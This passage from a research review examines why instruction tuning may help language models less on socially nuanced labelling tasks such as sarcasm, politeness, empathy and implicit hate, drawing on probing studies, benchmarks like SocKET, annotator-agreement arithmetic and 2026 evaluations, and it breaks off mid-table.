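Ghosh and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of tuned and untuned models using KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. In one set of runs with Llama 2 7B, LoRA produced a divergence of 0.48 over the first 5% of each sentence and 0.13 over the rest. LoRA mostly changed how sentences began, and the untuned model would have continued them in much the same way. Full tuning produced larger divergences of 1.08 and 0.59.

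Token probabilities can't reveal information that a model holds but doesn't use. *Represented but misread* looked for such information in six base models and their post-trained versions. It used probes, simple classifiers trained to read a property from a model's internal activations.

In one test, models judged whether statements, some containing a negation, were true. Probes separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model. Several base models still answered poorly, and post-training largely corrected this. The base models already represented whether the statements were true, and tuning led them to use this information in their answers, as the elicitation hypothesis predicts.

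In another test, the models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Probes again separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not. Post-training made the answers worse on average, lowering d′, the distance in standard deviations between a model's responses to the two kinds of text, by 0.34. Tuning can therefore make a model worse at using the information it represents, even if its answers are in the right form.

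Tuning also changed earlier steps in the models' processing, not only the form of the output, even where the base model already held the relevant information. For two models with saved checkpoints from each stage, the decline in judging authorship occurred during supervised fine-tuning. Combining layers from different checkpoints showed that it came mainly from the early layers. For negated statements, the way the models represented the statement itself also accounted for some of the improvement, and for much of it in one of the four models examined.

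A final experiment added 2,000 correctly labelled authorship judgements about news texts to a model's fine-tuning data. The model's answers improved on newspaper and textbook passages, but on chat messages it tended to mistake human writing for AI writing and vice versa. A probe trained on news texts in the base model made the same error, which suggests that the model had learned from the labels to base its answers on a cue that works for news but misleads in chats. The added data hardly changed what probes could detect from the texts themselves. Tuning on labelled social data could have a similar effect if, for instance, signs of politeness in one community mean something else in another.

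## What makes a task socially nuanced, and why tuning may help less there

A request that sounds friendly from an old colleague can sound presumptuous from a stranger, so its wording alone may not show whether it is polite. Dey, V Ganesan and colleagues (2024), in *Socialite-Llama*, write that models tuned on non-social tasks "seem to have poor social pragmatics", meaning they miss what people convey beyond the literal words. Possible reasons are that pretraining text leaves out too much about social life, task mixtures contain too few social tasks, and a single gold label does not suit questions on which people differ.

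### Four test cases for a definition

A task is socially nuanced if its answer depends on intentions, feelings, relationships or norms that the text does not state. Four invented examples test this definition:

| Text | Question | What the answer depends on | Socially nuanced? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I loved every minute of this film." | Is the review positive? | A feeling that the writer states | No |
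| "Great, another two-hour delay." | Is the traveller pleased? | A feeling that the words misstate | Yes |
| Asked to help with a move on Saturday, a friend replies, "I'd love to, but I'm up early on Sunday." | Will the friend help? | An intention that the reply only implies | Yes |
| "Your English is so good", said to a colleague who grew up speaking it | Is the remark offensive? | The relationship, and norms that differ between groups | Yes |

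The film review is a plain sentiment task. The writer names the feeling, so a reader can identify it without knowing anything else about the writer.

A reader who went by the word "great" would classify the remark about the delay as positive. To recognise the sarcasm, the reader has to know that travellers dislike delays. More context could change the answer, since a traveller who was hoping to miss a meeting might mean the remark sincerely.

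In the third example, the friend never says no, but the reader infers a refusal because an early start on Sunday is worth mentioning only as a reason to refuse. Linguists call this kind of implied meaning an implicature. A question about the same exchange can also be literal, such as which day the friend has to get up early. Whether a task is socially nuanced therefore depends on the question as well as the text.

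Many people would hear the remark about the colleague's English as a compliment, but someone who has heard it all their life may hear that they don't belong. One more fact about the speaker would settle the sarcasm and refusal examples, but people who know everything about the speaker and the setting may still disagree about this remark. The question therefore has a single answer only if it specifies whose reaction counts.

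Existing datasets differ in whose perspective they label. Dey and colleagues use one that records whether an author seemed to intend offence, another in which writers rated their own empathy, and a third that records the emotion a text would evoke in a reader. *Do LLMs Understand Social Knowledge?* (Choi, Pei and colleagues, 2023) includes a deception dataset that labels each message for both the sender's truthfulness and the receiver's view of it, so a model could be right about the receiver and wrong about the sender.

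Choi and colleagues use a broader definition, which counts any information about the wider function of an utterance and whether it suits its context as social. Their benchmark, SocKET, has 58 tasks from 35 datasets, grouped into humour and sarcasm, offensiveness, sentiment and emotion, trustworthiness, and other social factors such as politeness and empathy. One task uses the film-review sentences behind SST-2, so FLAN's tests included a social task by this definition. Most of those sentences don't qualify under the narrower definition, though a sarcastic one would.

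A dataset can mix plain and nuanced items. A politeness dataset, for example, probably contains some requests that a program could label correctly by looking for "please". Choi and colleagues raise a similar concern that good results in earlier work may have come from statistical and syntactic patterns instead of social understanding. A high score on a social dataset is therefore weak evidence about performance on the nuanced items unless researchers score those separately.

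### The argument and its objections

Each premise in the argument for smaller gains has an objection:

| Premise | Why tuning would help less | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text leaves social information out | Tuning cannot bring out a skill that the model lacks | Novels, forums and dialogue are in the training data too |
| Task mixtures hold few social tasks | The model gets little practice in social judgement | Later mixtures hold dozens of them |
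| One gold label misrepresents questions on which people differ | Tests count reasonable answers as wrong, and training hides them | The fault is in the labels, so different labels could fix it |

Each premise could be true or false regardless of the others. The premise about pretraining assumes that tuning mostly elicits existing skills. If tuning can easily teach new skills, gaps in the pretraining text would leave more for tuning to add, and social tasks could improve more than other tasks.

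### What pretraining text leaves out

In *Neural Theory-of-Mind?*, Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2022) make the fullest case for the pretraining premise. They offer it to explain why GPT-3 did poorly on questions about people's feelings and beliefs, but they describe it as speculation and did not test it. They start from pragmatics, the study of how people use context to convey and infer meaning. People often talk about relationships and personal experiences, whereas language models learn largely from what Sap and colleagues call static text, meaning self-contained documents for a general audience, such as news articles, books and Wikipedia pages. They give four reasons why such text might teach social understanding poorly.

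One reason is that writers leave out what they expect readers to know, a tendency known as reporting bias. A reporter covering a funeral won't explain that the mourners are sad or that a joke might hurt them. Some writing does explain these things, such as advice columns, etiquette guides and children's books. Sap and colleagues mention "Social Stories", which help autistic people with interpersonal skills. But they argue that text rich in social explanation is hard to find and expensive to create, while language models seem to need very large amounts of data.

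Text also shows which words someone used, but not why they used them or which words they decided against. Sap and colleagues give the example of someone who is asked where Taylor lives and answers, "Somewhere in the U.S." The listener infers that the speaker doesn't know or doesn't want to say from the absence of a more specific answer, which would otherwise have been easy to give.

A language model has some information about alternatives, because it learns a probability for every word that could have come next. It can learn that people usually answer this question with a town or a street. But the text rarely includes the speaker's reason for being vague, though a novelist might supply it.

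The third gap is in listeners' reactions. In conversation, speakers can see whether people understood a remark and how it affected them, then rephrase it. Static text lacks this feedback, so a model learns from a clear document and a baffling one in the same way. Forums are an exception, because replies show that a comment amused or annoyed someone. But only some readers reply, and one who felt hurt may have said nothing.

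Finally, Sap and colleagues draw on centering theory, according to which a text focuses mostly on one protagonist at a time. Writers are therefore more likely to describe what the main character thinks and wants than what everyone else does. This fits their finding that GPT-3 scored 5 to 15 percentage points higher on questions about the main person in a situation than on questions about others. They note that difficulty with pronouns may also have contributed to GPT-3's poor results on this test.

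Sap and colleagues classify books as static text, but novels are full of motives, misunderstandings and things characters avoid saying. Pretraining data are not all static either. Wei and colleagues list dialogue among the data for FLAN's base model. Sap and colleagues accept that dialogue might help and suggest it for future research.

These examples refute the claim that pretraining text contains no social information. They count less against the weaker claim that such information is too sparse or indirect for models to learn from efficiently. Written dialogue still lacks tone of voice, facial expressions and most of the history between the speakers. Researchers could test the weaker claim by varying the share of fiction and conversation in pretraining while keeping the total amount of text fixed. Without such a comparison, we can't tell from the four reasons or the objection how much the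 missing information matters.

Later training may fill some of the gaps. RLHF gives the model alternative wordings and readers' reactions to them, and Sap and colleagues mention human feedback as one way to add interaction to a model trained on static text. However, these readers usually judge which reply is more helpful, not what a speaker meant or how a third person would feel. Supervised tuning on conversations provides even less of this information because the loss normally leaves out the user's reactions.

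### Counting social tasks in two mixtures

Dey and colleagues write that existing instruction data "do not contain a significant amount of social science tasks", and that this limits what the resulting models can do for social scientists.

This is true of FLAN, which has no datasets labelled for politeness, empathy, hate, emotion, sarcasm or belief. Four of its 62 datasets (6.5%) cover sentiment. With FLAN's sampling weights, about one training example in 15 was a sentiment example, and the one-word answers made up an even smaller share of the tokens counted in the loss. A few other datasets, such as CosmosQA and SAMSum (chat conversations with summaries), involve people's motives or conversations, but they mainly test reading or summarisation.

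Super-NaturalInstructions contains many more social tasks. These counts come from a chart by Wang and colleagues and may be off by about one:

| Task type | Approximate number of tasks |
|---|---:|
| Sentiment analysis | 74 |
| Toxic language detection | 40 |
| Stereotype detection | 7 |
| Negotiation strategy detection | 7 |
| Ethics classification | 6 |
| Irony detection | 2 |
| All six types | 136 of 1,616 (8.4%) |
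| Without sentiment analysis | 62 of 1,616 (3.8%) |

This collection has about as many social tasks, not counting sentiment, as FLAN had datasets in total. But they make up less than 4% of the collection, and there are fewer of them than the roughly 90 tasks about executing simple programs and far fewer than the 394 translation tasks. The number of tasks also overstates their variety, because contributors often made several tasks from one dataset.

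Coverage is also uneven. There are dozens of tasks about toxic language, but none of the 76 task types is named after emotion, politeness or empathy, though individual tasks within a broader type may cover them. So if practice is what matters, models tuned on this collection should gain more on toxic language than on empathy. This is consistent with Iyer and colleagues' finding that toxicity detection improved strongly when they tuned OPT on more tasks, since their mixture included other toxicity datasets.

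Choi and colleagues' results also fit, though only loosely. In their 2023 zero-shot tests, Flan-T5 with 11 billion weights averaged 0.55 across SocKET, compared with 0.36 for an untuned T5 with 3 billion weights and 0.32 for random guessing. They suggest that Flan-T5 did well because its training included more than 1,000 tasks. Most of these came from Super-NaturalInstructions, so it had probably been trained on some similar judgements. But the two models differ in size, and Choi and colleagues counted invalid answers as wrong, so some of the difference may reflect answer format instead of social understanding.

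Enough datasets existed for developers to include many more social tasks than they did. Choi and colleagues identified more than 100 candidate datasets and tasks when they assembled SocKET, although they found only one or two for some abilities, such as recognising deceit.

It is hard to count the social tasks in the training data of current chat models. The data for Olmo 3 Instruct, for example, include many real conversations with chatbots. A conversation in which a user asks for help with an apology gives the model practice with a social situation, but it has no label for politeness or empathy.

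### The agreement ceiling

Disagreement between people limits how high any model can score. Suppose that people judge whether each of 100 posts is offensive. On 60 posts, 90% of people give the same answer, and on the other 40 posts, 60% do. The best possible labeller knows the more common answer for every post and always gives it. Its expected agreement with a randomly chosen person is

0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.78

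A gold label often comes from a majority vote of three annotators. If a share p of people favour the more common answer, the chance that it wins the vote is

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The first term is the chance that all three annotators choose it, and the second is the chance that exactly two do. The result is 0.972 for p = 0.90 and 0.648 for p = 0.60, so the best labeller matches the majority vote on 84% of the posts. Larger panels raise the ceiling:

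| Source of the gold label | 90% agreement | 60% agreement | All 100 posts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One person | 90% | 60% | 78% |
| Majority of 3 | 97% | 65% | 84% |
| Majority of 5 | 99% | 68% | 87% |
| Majority of 101 | 100% | 98% | 99% |

With 101 annotators, the test looks almost perfectly reliable, but four in ten people still disagree with the gold label on 40 of the posts. The vote establishes the majority view but does not reduce disagreement about the posts.

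Two randomly chosen people would agree on 70% of these posts. A model that scored 78% against one person's labels would do better than a typical person, even though 22% of its answers counted as errors. If "offensive" and "not offensive" were equally common overall, agreement between two people would give a Cohen's kappa of 0.40. Agreement in real datasets can be similarly low. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.27 for GoEmotions, an emotion dataset, and an agreement score of 0.46 for HateXplain, a hate speech dataset.

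A low ceiling makes gains look smaller. Suppose tuning takes a model three quarters of the way from a chance score of 50% to the ceiling. If the ceiling is 98%, the score rises by 36 points to 86%. If the ceiling is 78%, it rises by only 21 points to 71%. The tuning was equally effective in both cases. To compare plain and nuanced tasks fairly, researchers would have to divide each gain by the distance between chance and the ceiling.

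The highest score a model could reach on a task is rarely known, so researchers may use a fine-tuned classifier as a guide. In Choi and colleagues' study, the best classifier was a small model called DeBERTa-V3, which averaged 0.73 on SocKET. They conclude that models have significant room to improve, but some of the missing 0.27 may be disagreement that no model could overcome. The average is also low partly because they deliberately removed tasks on which a small BERT model scored above 0.95. A classifier may also score below the highest possible score because it is poor at the task, so its score cannot show how much models could still improve.

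### What the loss learns when people disagree

Majority votes also affect what a model learns. Suppose a model gives probability q to the answer "offensive" for a type of post that a share p of people find offensive. If each training label comes from one randomly chosen person, the average loss is

loss = −p × ln q − (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)

The loss is lowest when q equals p. If p is 0.60, the loss is 0.673 when the model's probability q is 0.60 and 0.984 when q is 0.90. Training on individual labels thus rewards the model for learning what share of people hold each view, even though no single label contains this information.

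If each label is the majority vote of three people, about 65% of such posts are labeled "offensive", so the best value of q rises to 0.65. With a panel of 101, it rises to 0.98. The percentages in the ceiling table are therefore also the probabilities that training moves the model toward. As panels grow, the model learns to be almost certain that a post is offensive even when only 60% of people would say so.

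Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Spectrum Tuning* that this reasoning holds when a model sees the data no more than about once. If it sees the same examples many times, it can memorise the label each post happened to receive and become overconfident even with individual labels.

A model that gives "offensive" a probability of 0.60 and one that gives it 0.98 will both choose that label, so their accuracy will be equal. Majority labels therefore explain why a model may misjudge how divided people are, but not why it would choose the wrong answer more often. Any effect of disagreement on accuracy has to come from the low ceiling it puts on scores, or from inconsistent labels that make the pattern harder to learn.

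A correct majority label can still be a poor answer when opinion differs between groups. Suppose the group that the remark about the colleague's English concerns makes up 20% of the annotators, and 90% of its members find the remark offensive, compared with 10% of everyone else. Overall, 26% of annotators find it offensive, so a majority vote among three of them will label it inoffensive 83% of the time. A model that learns this label agrees with 74% of all annotators but only 10% of the group concerned.

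*Beyond Majority Voting* attributes varied answers on subjective tasks to differences in annotators' social backgrounds, and warns that majority voting can bias the results. It counts sentiment analysis as subjective, along with hate speech, humour and sarcasm. Since people can also disagree about plain sentiment, disagreement would explain smaller gains from tuning on socially nuanced tasks only if people disagree more about those tasks.

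### Does post-training narrow the range of answers?

Sorensen and colleagues compared the pretrained and released instruction-tuned versions of three models from 2024 and 2025. In one test, they described a setting, asked a question and calculated how each model divided its probability among the permitted answers. They then measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the target distribution, which usually came from people's answers. This measure is zero when two distributions are identical. The tuned version was further from the target in 20 of 21 comparisons across seven datasets. The exception was Llama on a synthetic task about random draws from an urn.

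In a separate few-shot test, the models predicted one person's answers to the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, from other answers by the same person. The table shows each result before and after tuning. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right:

| | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Divergence from answers to global opinion questions, zero-shot | 0.094 → 0.270 | 0.088 → 0.274 | 0.108 → 0.163 |
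| Accuracy in predicting one person's answers, % | 42.1 → 40.4 | 41.1 → 40.6 | 41.6 → 39.4 |
| Calibration error on the same predictions | 0.015 → 0.223 | 0.020 → 0.191 | 0.012 → 0.024 |

Accuracy fell by at most 2.2 points, but Gemma and Qwen became far too confident in their top answers, with calibration error rising about fifteenfold for Gemma and almost tenfold for Qwen. This is roughly what the analysis of the loss predicts.

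Answer format does not explain why the tuned models were worse at reflecting how people's answers vary. In the zero-shot test, the pretrained models put only about half of their probability on permitted answers, much less than the tuned models did. Sorensen and colleagues rescaled the probabilities to cover permitted answers only, so this did not count against the pretrained models.

They also ran few-shot tests on a wider collection of tasks that require the model to adapt to a particular person or source, including opinions and subjective labelling. Tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in seven. On eight datasets that test general capabilities, it raised accuracy in eight of 24 comparisons and lowered it in two. The difference supports the idea that tuning helps less when there isn't one right answer for everyone. But the wider collection also includes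 random numbers and other non-social material, and the models had examples to learn from, so the result may not apply to zero-shot judgements of politeness or hate.

Sorensen and colleagues suggest that tuned models may have strong expectations that examples cannot override, or that developers have trained them too heavily on tasks with a single correct answer. They leave these explanations for later work, but some of their own training runs bear on them. The divergences below are averages over the three models and the seven datasets:

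| Version of the model | Training sequences | Divergence from the target |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pretrained | None | 0.083 |
| Supervised tuning on varied answers, one per prompt | 38,800 | 0.067 |
| Tuning on varied answers, smaller sample | 3,900 | 0.086 |
| Tuning on general capability data | 3,900 | 0.111 |
| Released instruction-tuned version | Not comparable | 0.228 |

Ordinary supervised tuning on individual answers did not narrow the range, and it brought the models slightly closer to the target than they had been after pretraining. With equally small samples, tuning on capability data, which usually have one correct answer, led to higher divergence than tuning on varied answers. So the choice of data matters, as the premise about gold labels implies.

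The released models diverged much more than any of the experimental runs. They had also had far more post-training, and the study does not separate the effects of supervised tuning from those of later stages. The study is good evidence that current post-training as a whole makes models worse at representing disagreement, but it does not show that instruction tuning is the cause. Sorensen and colleagues' method, which trains on many varied answers to each task, matched or improved on the pretrained models in 20 of 21 comparisons. This supports the objection that better labels could fix the problem.

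### What would count against each premise

If pretraining text lacks social information, a pretrained model should do poorly on socially nuanced items even when it has to choose among the permitted labels and is given a few solved examples. If it came close to the agreement ceiling under those conditions, the information must have been in the pretraining text. A probe that could detect sarcasm or an implied refusal from the pretrained model's activations would also be evidence of this, if it also worked on new kinds of text. It would also count against the premise if removing fiction and conversation from the pretraining data made no difference to social scores.

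If tuning helps less on social tasks because the task mixture contains too few of them, then replacing some ordinary tasks with social ones should improve performance even on a type of social task left out of training, such as empathy. If two mixtures of the same size, one with dozens of other social tasks and one with none, produced equal gains on empathy, a shortage of social tasks could not explain why those gains are small.

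To test the premise about gold labels, researchers could sort test items by how many annotators agreed. If disagreement is the main reason for small gains, gains should be small on contested items, but on items where nearly all annotators agree, they should be about as large as on plain tasks. Equally small gains on the agreed items would count against the premise, because disagreement cannot explain a model's errors there. This test requires datasets that publish every annotator's label, not just the majority vote.

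## Labelling emotion, politeness, empathy and hate without examples

Two studies from 2023 tested language models zero-shot on dozens of social labelling tasks. Choi and colleagues included untuned models, so their results indicate how much instruction tuning helped. Ziems and colleagues tested only tuned models, but they read the errors and suggested why some labels were much harder than others.

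### Fifty-eight tasks with and without tuning

Most questions in the SocKET benchmark are plain, such as whether a sentence is sarcastic or expresses empathy. Most scores are F1. For rating tasks, such as judging how funny a joke is from 0 to 5, the score is (r + 1) / 2, where r is the correlation between the model's ratings and people's. A model whose ratings are uncorrelated with people's therefore still scores 0.50.

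GPT-3.5 averaged 0.56 over the 58 tasks, about the same as the largest Flan-T5. Small classifiers fine-tuned separately on each task did much better. The best of them, DeBERTa-v3, has about 100 million weights, and even MiniLM, with 66 million, reached 0.67.

The last column of the table shows how far Flan-T5 got from guessing towards the fine-tuned classifier:

share of the gap = (zero-shot score − chance) / (classifier score − chance)

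| Group of tasks | Chance | Flan-T5 | GPT-3.5 | Fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3 | Share of the gap, Flan-T5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Humour and sarcasm | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 60% |
| Offensiveness | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 50% |
| Sentiment and emotion | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 66% |
| Politeness, empathy, intimacy, complaints | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 67% |
| Trustworthiness | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 45% |
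| All 58 tasks | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 56% |

Flan-T5 closed two thirds of the gap on the group of tasks that includes politeness and empathy but only half of the gap on offensiveness, even though its training data covered toxic language far better than politeness or empathy. If a shortage of social tasks in the training mixture were the main problem, Flan-T5 should have done best on offensiveness. This is only weak evidence against the shortage explanation, because the politeness and empathy group has just six tasks, and seven of the 24 offensiveness tasks come from a single dataset that uses specialised categories of hate.

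The overall share of 56% on SocKET doesn't show by itself that tuning helps less on social tasks. It is lower than the 72% that Tk-Instruct reached on its own unseen tasks, measured from untuned T5, but it falls within the range of FLAN's results on ordinary tasks. FLAN closed 89% of the distance from its untuned base model to the fine-tuned model on SST-2, 82% on OpenBookQA's science questions and 46% on the inference test ANLI R1.

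### Gains in format and gains in judgement

SocKET's main results set Flan-T5 beside a smaller untuned T5, but the appendix allows fairer comparisons, between tuned and untuned models of the same size:

| Untuned and tuned model | Weights, billions | Valid answers, % | Average score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| T5, Flan-T5 | 0.8 | 71 → 96 | 0.18 → 0.49 |
| T5, Flan-T5 | 3 | 44 → 97 | 0.36 → 0.53 |
| T5, Flan-T5 | 11 | 64 → 98 | 0.32 → 0.55 |
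| BLOOM, BLOOMZ | 1 | 74 → 98 | 0.31 → 0.42 |
| BLOOM, BLOOMZ | 7 | 91 → 99 | 0.28 → 0.48 |
| LLaMA, Alpaca | 7 | 80 → 100 | 0.38 → 0.43 |
| MPT, MPT-Instruct | 7 | 91 → 64 | 0.39 → 0.25 |

(The scores of 0.53 and 0.25 are averages of the models' results on the five groups, weighted by the number of tasks, so they may be off by about 0.01.)

Invalid answers counted as wrong, so much of T5's gain could come from giving valid answers more often. BLOOM with 7 billion parameters is more informative because 91% of its answers were already valid before tuning. Tuning raised that rate by only 8 points but raised the model's score by 20. Its valid answers were no better than guesses before tuning, and many were right afterwards.

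That still doesn't prove that tuning taught BLOOM to judge sarcasm or offence. A model that answers "yes" to almost every question also has a high valid-answer rate and a poor F1. If tuning removed that bias, the model's answers could start to reflect knowledge it already had.

Not every kind of tuning helped. Flan-T5 and BLOOMZ, which were trained on large collections of reformatted datasets, both improved a great deal. Alpaca, tuned on generated instructions with replies, gained only 5 points over LLaMA although it always gave a valid answer. MPT-Instruct did worse than MPT, partly because it gave fewer valid answers. Llama-2-7b-chat gave valid answers 99% of the time but scored 0.29, slightly below chance. Training in choosing from a set of labels seems to have mattered more on this benchmark than training in writing helpful replies.

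Across all the zero-shot models, Choi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between a model's number of weights and its score (0.27, p = 0.08), and almost none between number of weights and valid-answer rate. Larger Flan-T5 models did score higher than smaller ones, but going from 3 to 11 billion weights added only about two points.

### Four tasks with very different results

An average over 58 tasks hides large differences between them. Ziems and colleagues report results for each of their tasks separately, and four of those tasks cover emotion, politeness, empathy and hate. They drew up to 500 test items per task, balancing the classes as far as possible. They wrote one prompt, had GPT-3.5 paraphrase it four times, and averaged macro F1 over the five wordings. For comparison, they fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a small model from 2019, on each dataset and averaged three runs.

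| Task | Labels | Chance | Best zero-shot model | Fine-tuned RoBERTa | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Emotion in tweets | Six emotions | 16.7 | 70.8 (Flan-UL2) | 71.6 | 99% |
| Politeness of requests | Polite, neutral, impolite | 33.3 | 59.7 (GPT-4) | 75.8 | 62% |
| Implicit hate | Six types of hateful post | 16.7 | 32.3 (Flan-T5, 3B) | 62.5 | 34% |
| Empathy in peer support | Strong, weak or no exploration | 33.3 | 35.9 (Flan-T5, 11B) | 71.6 | 7% |

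Flan-UL2, an instruction-tuned model with 20 billion parameters, nearly matched the classifier on emotion. On empathy, the best model scored less than three points above chance. Cohen's kappa was also highest for emotion, at 0.65, followed by 0.38 for politeness, 0.20 for implicit hate and 0.04 for empathy.

Every model in this study had already had some instruction tuning, so these figures show the weaknesses that remained after tuning but can't measure how much it helped. Differences between successive OpenAI models hint at the effects of other training choices. The average classification score rose by 11 points from text-davinci-001 to text-davinci-002, which had the same kind of supervised tuning but more instruction data and a base model pretrained on code as well as text. Training with human feedback added another 3.5 points on average.

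Some of the low scores may reflect unusable output. GPT-4 scored 3.7 on implicit hate and 6.4 on empathy, while a program that gave every item the same label would have scored 4.8 and 16.7. GPT-4 may well have refused or given unreadable answers to many items, despite prompts designed to prevent this, so these two scores are weak evidence about its judgement.

### Everyday words and expert definitions

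Ziems and colleagues attribute the pattern to the origin of the labels. Words like "anger" and "joy" are part of everyday language, so they have roughly the same meaning in pretraining data as in the dataset. The labels for hate and empathy come from expert taxonomies, which give ordinary words special definitions or use terms that rarely occur elsewhere.

The empathy task is the clearest case. It uses posts from TalkLife, a peer-support site, and a framework in which a listener can react emotionally, interpret the other person's feelings, or explore the situation further. The test covers only exploration. Specific questions about the person's situation count as strong exploration, general questions as weak, and a reply without questions as none. In one exchange, someone writes that they were too hurt to do anything all day but stare at a screen. The person replying wishes they had even the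 will to play games, and says they daydream excessively instead. Many readers would find this reply empathetic, but its gold label is "no exploration" because it asks no questions. A brusque but specific question, such as "What happened at work?", would presumably be rated higher.

The implicit hate task is to sort posts, all of them hateful, into six types: incitement to violence, inferiority language, irony, stereotypes and misinformation, threats, and "white grievance". One post claims that a Jewish professor wants to abolish the white race. Its gold label is white grievance, but someone who hadn't read the annotators' instructions could reasonably choose misinformation.

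If models merely lack the right definition, solved examples should help. Ziems and colleagues tried three and five examples with the Flan models, and the results were erratic:

| Macro F1 with 0, 3 and 5 examples | Flan-T5, 11B | Flan-UL2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Empathy | 35.9, 29.8, 28.2 | 34.7, 41.5, 39.6 |
| Implicit hate | 29.6, 31.6, 35.1 | 32.0, 29.5, 25.9 |
| Politeness | 51.9, 44.2, 50.3 | 53.4, 43.6, 53.9 |

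However, this is a poor test of the explanation, because five examples can't illustrate six types of hate, let alone the boundaries between them. Putting the annotators' full instructions in the prompt would be a better test.

Politeness doesn't fit the explanation very well. The best model scored 16 points below the classifier, even though "politeness" is an everyday word and the gold labels came from non-expert crowd workers who judged requests by their own sense of workplace norms.

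### Wrong answers and wrong gold labels

Ziems and colleagues also examined up to 50 errors per task that the best models shared. On implicit hate, the models overused the label for stereotypes, with false-positive rates of 71% for text-davinci-003 and 65% for GPT-3.5. Under the dataset's definition, a post is a stereotype only if it ties a group to particular characteristics. The models seemed to apply the label to any post that named a group, since 86% of the false positives contained an identity term. That figure would be more convincing if compared with the percentage of other posts that contain identity terms, because hate groups usually name their targets.

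GPT-3.5 similarly favoured general labels for figurative language and tended to choose "metaphor". In seven of the ten genuine errors on which all the models agreed, they labelled a simile as a metaphor, even though similes usually contain "like" or "as".

On politeness, the models failed in different ways. The table shows the share of requests in each class that a model labelled correctly:

| | Polite | Neutral | Impolite |
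|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flan-T5, 3B | 70.4% | 62.0% | 45.2% |
| text-davinci-002 | 43.9% | 82.9% | 40.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.8% | 75.9% | 9.0% |

GPT-3.5 missed more than nine in ten impolite requests. All three models mislabelled the same 81 of the 498 requests, and they gave the same wrong label to 54 of these. All 81 were direct or indirect questions, and 79 mentioned the writer or the reader ("I", "you"). Ziems and colleagues conclude that models struggle with questions of this form. But requests between editors are usually questions addressed to "you", so the pattern may just reflect how requests in the dataset are worded.

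Many of the models' apparent errors on emotion came from wrong or debatable gold labels. The researchers read 50 tweets on which every model disagreed with the gold label and judged at least 18 of the labels to be wrong. In a further 17 cases for Flan-UL2 and 15 for GPT-3.5, the model's answer was defensible. For instance, "i feel that the sweet team really accomplished that" has the gold label "love", and a model answered "joy". The 36% error rate in this sample can't be extended to the whole dataset, because bad labels are concentrated among tweets on which every model disagrees with the label. Still, the labels came from an automatic procedure rather than from annotators reading each tweet, and their errors limit what a high score on this test can mean.

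### Is a trained classifier a fair comparison?

A classifier fine-tuned on politeness data also learns how the annotators used the middle category, which topics tend to go with which label, and any regular mistakes in the labels. It can learn shortcuts too, and the classifier's score of 99.2 on figurative language is probably due in part to the words "like" and "as". An instruction-tuned model gets only a question and a list of options, so it has to infer what the dataset's creators meant by them.

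Ziems and colleagues say they included the classifiers for reference, not as a fair comparison of methods. As a test of social understanding, the comparison favours the classifier, because part of its lead comes from knowledge of one dataset, which may not carry over to requests from another website. The classifier may also depend heavily on suitable training data. In classifying tweets as for or against Donald Trump, the fine-tuned model scored 36.1, barely above chance, while GPT-4 scored 76.0 without any examples.

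The comparison can still help a social scientist who needs 100,000 labels decide whether to pay people to label a training set. In 2023, this was clearly worth doing for politeness, implicit hate and empathy. The comparison also shows that disagreement between annotators can't explain why zero-shot models scored no higher than 36 on empathy. RoBERTa, a small classifier, scored 71.6 on the same task, so the gold labels follow some pattern that a model can learn from the text.

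### Which gaps had closed by 2026

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, ran 19 newer language models on 18 of the same tasks, with the same test items and the prompts from 2023. They added one line asking how confident the model was, which hardly affected accuracy in a trial. The scores below belong to the best model on each task in September 2026, which was Claude Opus 5 for hate and emotion and Gemini 3.1 Pro for politeness and empathy:

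| Macro F1 | Best in 2023 | Best in 2026 | Fine-tuned RoBERTa | Share of the gap, 2023 | Share of the gap, 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Implicit hate | 32.3 | 59.7 | 62.5 | 34% | 94% |
| Politeness | 59.7 | 67.8 | 75.8 | 62% | 81% |
| Emotion | 70.8 | 61.9 | 71.6 | 99% | 82% |
| Empathy | 35.9 | 31.4 | 71.6 | 7% | Below chance |

The strongest models have almost closed the gap on implicit hate, which counts against the idea that models can't apply expert definitions without training on the dataset. Llama 4 Scout and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 26.7 and 32.5, about what Flan-T5 scored in 2023. The improvement might also come from leaked data, since the hate dataset has been public since 2021 and newer models' pretraining data may have included it or papers that explain its categories. Ziems and colleagues warned about such leaks and left the problem to later work.

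On politeness, half of the 16-point gap remains. It might be smaller with other settings, since Ibrahim and Zaki ran the OpenAI and Gemini models at low reasoning effort. But choosing the best of 19 models after seeing the test results makes the remaining gap look a little too small.

Elsewhere, zero-shot models have overtaken the classifier on three tasks where it led in 2023. They now score 83.9 against the classifier's 81.6 on spotting misinformation in headlines, and 84.9 against 62.3 on deciding whether a word has the same sense in two texts. Their lead on identifying the political leaning of a sentence, 65.3 against 64.8, is too small to mean much. They still trail the classifier by four points on humour.

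Results for recent models are less favourable on the dataset from *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text* (2026), which covers how sentences present people in terms of warmth and competence. For competence, BERTweet, a small model fine-tuned on the task, had the highest accuracy, although GPT-4o had the highest F1 in one comparison. GPT-5.2 did not reliably beat older models, and including solved examples in the prompt made results worse.

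Ibrahim and Zaki also provide a cleaner before-and-after comparison than SocKET. They compared Qwen3-0.6B-Base, an untuned model with 600 million weights, with a version trained by reinforcement learning to choose among options and state its confidence. Both models had to pick one of the permitted letters, so neither could lose points for an invalid answer.

| Macro F1 | Chance | Untuned | Trained to choose |
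|---|---:|---:|---:|
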